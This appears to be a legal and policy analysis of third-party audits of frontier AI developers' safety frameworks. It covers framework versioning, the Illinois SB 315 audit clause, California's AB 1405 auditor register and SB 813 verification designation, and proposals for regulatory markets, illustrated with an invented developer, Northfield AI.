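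Model B breaks version 1 but satisfies version 2. Northfield would argue that version 2 applied from 12 June because the 30-day rule lets a company change its framework first and publish the change later. The state could reply that a developer must publish the framework it follows, and that version 1 was the only published framework on 20 June. The laws do not expressly settle the point. Northfield's reading fits the 30-day rule better, but it would let a dishonest company release a model, then write and backdate a rule permitting the release. A company can avoid the dispute by having each version take effect only on publication.

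A framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, so once version 2 took effect, Northfield would have to follow it in its continuing duties for Model A, such as monitoring and security. Version 2 would also apply if Northfield substantially modified Model A in October and released it again. It would not require Northfield to revisit its original decision to release Model A.

An auditor can reach these conclusions only if Northfield has kept the evidence. The five-year retention rule for redacted information does not expressly cover superseded versions. The Illinois auditor's right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit is no help if the company has deleted them. Northfield should archive:

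- the full, unredacted text of each version, a comparison with the version before it and the justification for the change;
- separate records of when it approved each version, put it into effect and published it;
- for each release, the exact model and test used, the scores, the signed decision and the version of the framework that staff applied.

Northfield also needs to protect the dates from later alteration. On the day it approves each version, it could lodge a copy with an outside law firm or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Latham & Watkins lists procedures for managing framework changes among the internal controls a developer might set up before its first Illinois audit.

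Anthropic already keeps dated copies of its old policies online. For most of its recent revisions it also publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version, though its log lists none for version 3.0, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite. In 2024 it disclosed that staff had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update first. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a better test, but an auditor would still have to record that the company had changed its testing before updating its policy.

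The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a developer revised its framework that often, released ten models in a year and tracked three kinds of risk, a yearly audit would cover thirty decisions about capability thresholds, and the auditor would have to match each one to the right version of the framework.

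### Yearly review or review on a trigger?

A yearly review is also slow compared with the pace of at least one developer, which went through five versions of its framework in less than five months. A company that finishes its review in January could release a far more capable model in February, and its next review would not be due for another eleven months.

With a fixed date, anyone can tell whether the company met it. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. If the deadline had been "when appropriate", there would have been no delay to report. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which suggests that a cycle can be too short. Reviews on a fixed schedule also catch gradual changes that no single event would reveal.

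Triggers focus attention on times when risk may have changed, but some are easier to apply than others. A capability threshold is harder to apply because the developer has to judge whether a model has crossed it, even though it seems the most relevant trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on that judgement alone.

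An incident is a clearer trigger for updating the framework, but the statutory definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to be the only trigger, because a company should reconsider its safeguards before anyone is hurt.

The release of a new model is the most practical trigger for reviewing a framework, because the release is public and the developer must prepare a transparency report then anyway. The developer could briefly check at each release whether the framework's tests and thresholds still suit the model, and do a full review once a year. The laws allow this but do not require it. A framework must describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but a developer with no such criteria can apparently say so. If a developer does commit to a review before every release, that commitment becomes part of its framework and the state can penalise it for skipping one, at least until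 it revises the framework to remove the commitment.

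## What does the Illinois audit require, and how does it differ from earlier proposals?

From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which covers frameworks and transparency. The developer must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions. Much of the wording comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also set safety duties for the auditor to check, which Illinois left out.

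### Audit clauses that never took effect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required annual audits from 1 January 2026. (Committee amendments had earlier proposed 2028, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.) The auditor would have checked compliance with a section that required developers to do much more than produce documents. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. An auditor could hardly have checked those duties without judging whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

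SB 1047 would also have made the auditor's work easier by requiring a developer to write its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have had to record its tests so that outsiders could repeat them. A state agency would have issued regulations for the audits. The attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report, and auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules would have faced fines.

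In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it lacked an empirical basis. He did not single out the audits.

SB 53 had no audit clause when it reached an Assembly committee in July 2025. The committee added one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The clause would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The committee presented the audits as a way to carry out the recommendations of the study that Newsom had commissioned, although that study emphasised outside evaluation of models, which is a different activity. SB 53 became law two months later without the clause.

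An early version of New York's RAISE Act had an audit clause too. Accounts conflict on when New York dropped it, but the law that takes effect in January 2027 does not contain one.

An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, dealt most directly with vague promises. It would have required the auditor to report breaches of the developer's protocol, cases of "ambiguous compliance", and any passage too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had complied. If a company had promised to consult experts "where appropriate", the auditor would have had to report that nobody could check the promise, and the company would have had to publish that finding. The General Assembly did not enact HB 3506, and the audit clause it did enact has no equivalent requirement.

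### How SB 315 passed

When a senator introduced SB 315 in January 2025, it made only technical changes to Illinois's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. State senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced the whole text with an AI bill on 11 May 2026, and the Senate passed it ten days later.

Edly-Allen had already proposed third-party audits in February in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which combined them and other rules for frontier developers with child-protection rules for large chatbot providers. Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, introduced a matching bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

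The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 for it on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which lists sponsors from both parties. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. Latham & Watkins give the date as 7 July, but the Daily Herald reports that he signed it on a Monday, which supports the earlier date. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

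OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups including NetChoice and TechNet opposed it. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators wanted to establish a "de facto" national standard and that industry lobbyists had urged them to do so. That helps explain why most of the Act resembles the laws of California and New York, since companies that must already obey those laws benefit when a third state copies them. Neither state requires an audit, however, so the wish for a common standard does not explain why Illinois added one.

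### Two drafts, eight days apart

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May was the first draft of the bill to address AI. Its audit clause followed SB 1047 closely, in places word for word. On 19 May Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) with a much longer audit clause, and the General Assembly enacted that clause unchanged.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | HB 3506 (not enacted) | SB 315, draft of 11 May | SB 315 as enacted |
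|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 1 January 2026 | No separate date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Breaches the auditor must report | Any identified | Any, including ambiguous ones | Any identified | Material deviations |
| Rules on the auditor | Best practices and state regulations | "Reputable" | Best practices | Competence; no financial interests; no pay tied to results |
| What the state can see on request | Unredacted report | Unredacted report | Report with only the redactions that federal law requires | Report with redactions, including for trade secrets |
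| Deadline for publishing | None | 90 days after completion | None | 30 days after receipt |

The rewrite improved on the 11 May draft, which would have let a developer hire an auditor that owned shares in the developer, or pay the auditor a bonus for a favourable report, as long as the audit could still be called independent. The draft also would not have required the auditor to explain its methods. But under the rewrite, the auditor no longer has to report every breach it finds, the state receives less information, and developers may impose security restrictions on the auditor.

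The second draft also delayed the audits by a year, which gives auditors and developers time to prepare. The California committee proposed 2030 for the same reason. But Edly-Allen also delayed the framework duty by a year, so both duties begin on the same day under the enacted text. If she had delayed only the audits, the first auditors would have had a full year of compliance with the framework to examine.

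### Hiring the auditor

A developer must "annually retain a third party" to perform the audit, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing it. A developer that hires its auditor in December could therefore receive the report well into the following year. The state can penalise a developer that fails to have the audit performed, even if it has signed a contract with an auditor. A developer may use the same auditor for any number of years.

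The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by having worked with such experts, even if its partners lack that expertise. Illinois does not license or approve auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

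The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors already have such standards, but critics object that nobody has yet written any for frontier AI.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This plainly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or a developer that has invested in its auditor. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule also excludes an audit firm that earns, say, $20 million a year advising the developer on its software. A court might treat those fees as ordinary business. If one employee of the auditor owns shares in the developer, the firm itself arguably has no financial interest, but its report must disclose the employee's conflict.

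The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. The developer can still choose a more lenient firm the next year, which gives an auditor that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient.

### Which duties the auditor checks

The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which contains more than the framework duties but less than the whole Act. Summaries differ on whether the audit covers the whole Act or only the framework duties, but the enacted text supports neither reading.

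| Inside the audit (section 10) | Outside the audit |
|---|---|
| Publishing and following the framework | Reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Reviewing it yearly and publishing material changes | Filing the annual disclosure statement and paying the state's fees |
| Transparency reports for new and substantially modified models | Protecting whistleblowers |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | |
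| The ban on materially false or misleading statements | |
| The limits on redactions | |
| The audit rules themselves | |

A developer could thus hide a critical safety incident from the state, or fire an employee for reporting one, and still receive a clean audit. The audit can still cover some of these failures, because a framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents and the developer must follow its framework. Suppose Northfield AI, the invented company of the earlier sections, promises in its framework to report every critical safety incident to Illinois within 72 hours. If it fails to do so, it breaches the framework, and the breach falls within the audit. If Northfield leaves the promise out, the auditor has no duty to check whether it reports incidents, which gives the company a small reason to leave it out.

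The ban on misleading statements may take more of an auditor's time than the rest of the section. It could cover a blog post or an interview in which an executive describes the company's safety testing, because it is not limited to documents that the Act requires. To check compliance, the auditor would have to collect such statements and compare them with internal records. A large company makes too many statements in a year to check them all, so the auditor will have to choose a sample.

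Because the audit covers compliance with the audit rules themselves, auditors from the second year on can check whether the developer published the previous report on time and whether its redactions were necessary.

### What the auditor may see

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The clause does not mention staff interviews or access to the models, and it does not specify who decides what is necessary if the auditor and developer disagree. An auditor that cannot get a document has no procedure for asking the state to intervene, but it could record the refusal in its report or decline to certify the results.

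Developers may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Under the Act, a developer may, for example, restrict the auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing materials, require it to work on the premises, and bind it to confidentiality. There is good reason for this, since an auditor's laptop containing Northfield's pathogen questions and the model's best answers would be a target for theft.

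But auditors normally keep records of what they examined so that colleagues can review their conclusions and they can defend them later. Suppose Northfield lets two auditors read 1,000 filter results in a locked room and forbids them to take notes. They may leave convinced that the filters blocked 992 requests, but their firm would have no records to support that finding. The developer's right to restrict note-taking therefore conflicts with its duty to hire someone who works to accepted auditing standards. The parties could compromise by keeping the auditor's notes in a safe at the developer's office, which the Act permits but does not require.

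### What the report must contain

The auditor's report must include:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, an explanation of them and their rationale, and any recommendations for ensuring compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for implementation;
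- the names of the people involved in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people had;
- the methodology, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The item on internal controls comes from SB 1047, which required a developer to put senior staff in charge of compliance and the auditor to assess how it had done so. Illinois copied the second requirement without the first. If Northfield has put nobody in charge, its auditor must presumably report that, even though no express rule requires Northfield to appoint someone. Readers may therefore learn more from the assessment of internal controls than from the verdict on compliance, because the auditor must judge how well the company's arrangements work, not just whether they exist.

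The methodology similarly helps readers judge the audit's conclusions. They can give those conclusions less weight if the auditor examined only three of ten releases, or read policies without looking at any test results.

### "Substantially complied" and "material deviations"

The Act does not define either term. Suppose Northfield releases ten models in a year and follows its framework exactly for nine. For the tenth, staff finish every test on time, but the chief risk officer signs the release decision two days late. Most auditors would probably treat the delay as immaterial and could leave it out of the report.

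Now suppose that staff skipped the pathogen test for the tenth model. Under the Act, an auditor who counts breaches could defend a finding that Northfield substantially complied, since it still followed its framework nine times out of ten. But an auditor could also defend the opposite finding by considering the test's purpose, since it was the company's main protection against releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

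Financial auditors face the same problem but have a settled standard, which is broadly that an error is material if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. That standard is harder to apply to a safety framework, because a customer choosing a chatbot, a state official and a neighbour of the laboratory rely on the framework for different things. Small breaches can also add up. Ten late signatures suggest that the chief risk officer approves releases after the company has already made them, even though a single late signature means little.

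There is a fair case for leaving out trivial breaches, because a company with thousands of employees will make many small mistakes, and listing them all could bury the serious ones. But the draft of 11 May would have let readers decide for themselves which breaches were serious and compare the lists from year to year. The enacted clause sets only a minimum, so an auditor can still list minor breaches in an appendix, though the developer, which pays for the report, may not encourage it.

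The auditor reports separately on substantial compliance and on material deviations, so a report could apparently find both. A developer could then begin its public summary with "substantially complied" and mention a deviation, such as a skipped test, further down. A finding of substantial compliance would not protect the developer from the attorney general, because the penalty for failing to comply with a framework has no exception for substantial compliance.

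The Act also does not specify how sure the auditor must be. The auditor could base a description of compliance on a signed statement that Northfield ran its test, or on the test's original output, which would give more assurance.

### Who receives which copy

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions" on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

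The state does not receive the full report, although some summaries say it does. The Act also gives both offices access on request, but again "with redactions", to the extent that its general redaction rules (which cover trade secrets, among other things) allow. This right may still be useful, because the state could ask for a fuller copy if the "appropriate" redactions for the public turn out to be broader than the general rules permit.

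Another provision may have caused the confusion. The Act exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession, and any working papers the state obtains, from public records requests. Legislators evidently expected the state might sometimes have the full report. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit. But the exemption does not require anyone to provide it.

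The Illinois attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to investigate a company based on a report that the company has redacted. The company must generally explain its redactions, so officials will at least know where to ask questions. SB 1047 would have put officials in a better position by giving California's attorney general the unredacted report on request.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is ...". SB 1047 tied the equivalent period to "the covered model". Under the Illinois wording, the period arguably lasts until five years after the developer withdraws its last frontier model, which could be decades for a successful company. The duty does not cover the evidence behind the report.

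### A first audit, step by step

Suppose Northfield has been a large frontier developer since before 2027. It then owes its first audit from 1 January 2028, without the 90-day grace period for newly large companies. One possible schedule looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect; duties on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements begin |
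| 1 January 2028 | The duties to publish and follow a framework and to hire an auditor begin |
| October 2028 | Northfield hires an auditor, and they agree to examine the whole of 2028 |
| January to March 2029 | The auditor examines the year's records |
| 31 March 2029 | The auditor delivers its signed report |
| 30 April 2029 | Last day for Northfield to publish the summary and redacted report and send the report to the state |

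The Act sets only the two January dates and the final 30-day period. On this schedule, the public would see the first report sixteen months after the audit duty began. The state emergency management agency's first annual report, in which it may recommend changes to the Act, is due by 1 January 2029, and the agency could easily publish it before seeing any audits.

The Act also does not define the period that an audit must examine. A first audit can review compliance with the framework requirement only from 1 January 2028, because Illinois did not require a framework before then. The transparency reports and other duties already applied in 2027, so an auditor could reasonably examine that year as well. The clause calls for an audit of compliance with the section and does not exclude earlier conduct, although Northfield might object that nobody had a duty to be audited in 2027.

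A developer might prefer a shorter period. Northfield could hire its auditor in January 2028 and agree that the audit will cover only January to May. The audit would then include the March release of Model A, which complied fully with Northfield's framework, but not the release of Model B on 20 June, when it was unclear which version of the framework applied. If the second audit covered the calendar year 2029, nobody would audit the release of Model B.

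The Act does not expressly require each audit period to begin where the last one ended. A conscientious auditor would probably refuse to leave a gap, and the requirement to follow accepted auditing standards might give it grounds to. Developers and auditors could prevent gaps by agreeing to consecutive twelve-month periods in their first contract.

### What the auditor need not judge

The auditor verifies whether the developer complied with section 10 and its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. This limits the move from transparency to verification that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes. If Northfield raised its threshold to 199 out of 200 and followed the new rule, the auditor could report full compliance. The developer need not adopt the auditor's recommendations, which concern how it can improve its "policies and processes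 for ensuring compliance", not how it can make its models safer.

Illinois had practical reasons not to make auditors judge whether a framework's tests and thresholds are adequate. Experts disagree about which ones are, so an auditor would have to rely on its own opinion, and one auditor could approve a framework that another would reject.

SB 1047 would have left some of that uncertainty in place. Its standard was reasonable care, which courts apply in negligence cases without a detailed rulebook for every industry. But courts hear both sides, and the losing party can appeal. An auditor reaches its conclusion privately and is paid by the company it is judging. Courts' ability to apply the standard therefore does not show that auditors could apply it well.

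The enacted clause still allows a fuller audit, because it lists what the report must include without forbidding anything else. A developer that wanted an outside opinion on its thresholds could ask for one in the auditor's contract, and would then have to publish it.

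## Who may act as an auditor, and who checks the auditors?

In Illinois, a large frontier developer will choose and pay its own auditor, so it can replace one whose findings it dislikes. The Illinois Act bars financial interests between developer and auditor, and pay that depends on the audit's results. The state will not license auditors or inspect their work. California does not require audits, but it has begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates an optional state designation for auditors with proven expertise.

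Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that independent evaluators can have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### AB 1405: a compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The statutory text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The rule covers AI of any size, so it also applies to someone auditing a hiring tool under a California statute.

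To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, a list of the California laws it audits under, and its standard operating procedure. It does not have to pass an examination or show a minimum amount of experience. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The stricter rules apply once an auditor has registered. It must not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests. It would probably exclude a firm that earns $20 million a year advising the developer on software. Reasonable pay for the audit itself does not count as a conflict.

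Suppose an invented firm, Harbour Assurance, wants to audit Northfield AI, the fictional developer of the earlier sections. Under AB 1405:

- If Harbour designed Northfield's pathogen filters, it cannot conduct an audit that requires it to evaluate them.
- If one of Harbour's staff ran Northfield's pathogen tests until eight months ago, Harbour cannot assign her to an audit of those tests. The bar lasts twelve months.
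- If another worked in Northfield's payroll office until last month, that bar does not apply, because he had no material part in the work under audit.
- Harbour's lead auditor cannot seek or negotiate a job at Northfield while she is working on the audit, but she can apply the day after it ends.

An earlier draft would have made the lead auditor wait twelve months after the audit before joining Northfield. Without that wait, she might go easy on a company she hopes to join. But a long ban could discourage experts from becoming auditors, since the developers they audit are among the main employers in their field.

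AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own professional standards and their report covers the required subject matter. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids making accountants follow two sets of rules, but it gives much of the oversight to a board set up to regulate accounting rather than AI.

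#### Reports, records and complaints

The auditor must report the results and supporting evidence, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and, where appropriate, remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor must also disclose anything in the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. If Northfield refused to show Harbour its filter results, Harbour would have to report that. The Illinois Act has no equally explicit requirement.

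The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years. This requirement can conflict with the limits on note-taking that Illinois allows, so an auditor subject to both laws would have to agree on secure storage before starting work.

AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. Neither the auditor nor the company has to publish the report or send it to the state, whereas Illinois developers must do so with a redacted copy.

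AB 1405 lets the agency investigate when someone reports a violation but does not require routine inspections, which makes lenient auditors harder to detect. A company that has received a lenient report is unlikely to complain about it, and outsiders may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to know, and the statute protects them from retaliation if they report a violation to the authorities. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general.

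It is unclear whether an Illinois audit counts as a covered AI audit under California's AB 1405, so a cautious auditor would register. "State law" in a California statute would normally mean California law, and the registration form covers only California laws. But a developer will probably use one framework for both states, so an Illinois auditor would examine controls that the developer also needs to comply with SB 53. AB 1405 exempts audits required by other statutes that became operative before its own "effective dates", and this exemption might cover the Illinois audit.

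### SB 813: an optional designation

SB 813 lets an auditor apply to the same agency to be designated an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a "voluntary flexible framework". The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the assessment methods. This goes further than AB 1405, which concerns audits of a company's compliance. A specialist in model evaluations could apparently become an IVO without conducting compliance audits.

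By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes the 2028 date as a deadline for certifying IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the results.

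The procedures for ending a designation must take account of departures from appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, doubts about the IVO's integrity or competence, and cybersecurity lapses.

Once designated, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding. It does not have to report what it found at the companies it assessed, so officials could not use these reports to see whether it approves every client. An earlier draft of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required IVOs to report whether existing safeguards were adequate to reduce the risks they had observed.

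The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know how the systems work, but the companies have an interest in criteria that their preferred auditors can meet.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires any company to have an audit. SB 813 expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or operating AI in California, and AB 1405 regulates only people who conduct covered audits. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor either.

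### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives developers one modest reason to have an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", the case.

If one of Northfield's models helped someone make a pathogen and the victims sued for negligence, Northfield could cite its audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The victims could reply that the auditor examined signatures but never tested the filters. The judge or jury would decide how much the audit counted. Courts often treat compliance with an industry's customary practice in much the same way, so the clause may change little beyond discouraging arguments over whether an audit is relevant.

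The 2025 draft would have given developers much stronger protection. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models. If a model was certified at the time of an injury, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise. Victims suing for negligence generally have to prove carelessness anyway, but the presumption would have given the certificate a fixed legal weight, perhaps enough to defeat a weak claim early.

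A rewrite removed the presumption and the attorney general's role in designation. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very useful to them. Under the enacted clause, a superficial audit is less useful to developers because victims can challenge it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises that an audit can help mitigate liability, which is right, though an audit does not give developers immunity. The benefit is not available yet because the agency has not identified any standards.

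### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the Government Operations Agency to finish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to set up the register by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early. The order does not change the date from which auditors must register, so registration will be voluntary for the first thirteen months.

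It also asked the agency to consider, with the help of national experts, several stronger measures. These included requiring every large frontier developer to have IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations, and requiring independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. An auditor on site could watch how staff use an unreleased model, instead of reading about it a year later. But auditors who work alongside a company's staff every day may grow reluctant to criticise them, so auditors might need to change companies regularly.

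The agency's November recommendations keep the idea of independent verification. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) does not specify whether the auditors would work on site.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies. State assignment would address the basic conflict more directly than anything in the two statutes, because a company could not reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

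None of this is law yet, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The recommendations go to the legislature, which is due to return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, but the statement quoted by CalMatters does not mention auditors.

Virginia's SB 384 only orders a study of the IVO model, so the state would need further legislation before it could designate any IVOs.

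### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, one of the four experts who advised on California's recommendations, helped originate the idea behind IVOs. She and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the proposal in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They proposed having private firms do the regulating under government supervision.

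In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but can choose which. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short. Private regulators have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to make AI safe, because companies will prefer the one that achieves the required outcome at the lowest cost.

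The organisation Fathom brought the idea to California. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the group that proposed it. The 2025 draft resembled a regulatory market in several ways, since private bodies would have set requirements for AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that didn't meet them.

The enacted law kept the state's power to decide who is designated as an IVO but left out most other parts of a full regulatory market. Companies do not have to buy an IVO's services, an IVO cannot stop a release, and the state has not set any outcomes for IVOs to achieve. Experience under SB 813 will therefore provide little evidence about whether a full regulatory market would work.

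### Would auditors compete on leniency?

Competition may not improve audits the way it usually improves other services, because the developer buys the audit but much of the benefit goes to the public. Suppose two firms offer to audit Northfield for the same fee. One would report that Northfield skipped a pathogen test, and the other would accept the staff's claim that they "substantially" completed it. If Northfield wants a lenient audit, it will hire the second firm, and the first will have to lower its standards or lose business.

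The small number of potential clients makes this worse. SaferAI's study graded the frameworks of only twelve companies, and some of those may fall below the state laws' thresholds. An auditor with four clients could lose a quarter of its income if one of them left over a harsh report.

However, developers do not always prefer a lenient auditor. A report from a firm known for approving everything will not reassure a bank or persuade a jury. Northfield might pay more for a strict auditor if its customers cared how strict the auditor was and could tell. Designating IVOs could help customers identify the more expert firms, but customers would still need to know what those firms found.

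**State designation and revocation.** The state can refuse to designate a weak auditor or remove one that becomes lenient, but it first has to detect the leniency. Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on measuring outcomes, which works for frequent harms such as road accidents, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a strict auditor's clients together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a lenient auditor's clients have a 1% chance. After five years, the lenient auditor's clients would still have about a 95% chance of having caused no catastrophe. Officials would instead have to repeat a sample of each auditor's work, which neither California law requires.

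Revocation must also be a serious penalty for the auditor. An auditor removed from California's register after 2028 could no longer conduct covered AI audits, while one that lost only its IVO designation could keep working without the title. Officials might hesitate to remove any auditor if only three firms in the country could do the work.

If victims could sue careless auditors, leniency would become more expensive. Fines, such as those in the vetoed SB 1047, suit everyday misconduct. Damages are a weaker deterrent for catastrophic risk because a firm worth $20 million cannot pay for a $1 billion disaster. The threat of such a lawsuit might also drive careful firms out of the market.

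A rotation rule would require a developer to change auditors every few years. An auditor that knew it had to leave would have less to gain from pleasing its client. But new auditors need time to understand a company, and the developer could still look for a lenient successor. Financial auditors have longer experience with rotation. Neither Illinois nor AB 1405 requires it.

Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. This would help little if each developer still chose its own auditor, because a lenient firm would keep attracting clients. Taking the choice away from developers matters more than changing who pays. If a state agency assigned auditors at a fixed fee, Northfield could pay its auditor directly without influencing whether that auditor got the next contract.

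The November recommendations include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, and auditors would still be paid by the companies they audit.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who inspects the auditor? | Who can remove the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | Developer | No state body | Developer, by hiring another |
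| AB 1405, from 2029 | Audited company, from the register | Usually the audited company | State agency, after a complaint; accountancy board for accountants | State agency, from the register |
| SB 813 | Company, if it wants an IVO | Company, at market rates | State agency, through procedures it has yet to write | State agency, but only from the list of IVOs |
| Regulatory markets | Company, from licensed regulators | Company | Government | Government |
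| California's November 2026 recommendations | Possibly the state | AI companies, with a surcharge | State | State |

A state agency that assigns auditors might choose one that does not understand the developer's systems, or favour firms with political connections. It would need published criteria, enough qualified firms to choose from, and perhaps a random choice among them.

### Who could do the work today?

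No single type of organisation yet has all the skills needed for an audit. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, understand the models. Accounting firms know how to sample records and test internal controls, and already answer to a professional regulator. Universities have experts too, and SB 813 expressly counts academic institutions and nonprofits among potential auditors. For a first Illinois audit, an accounting firm might sign the report and hire evaluators for the technical work, which the Act allows.

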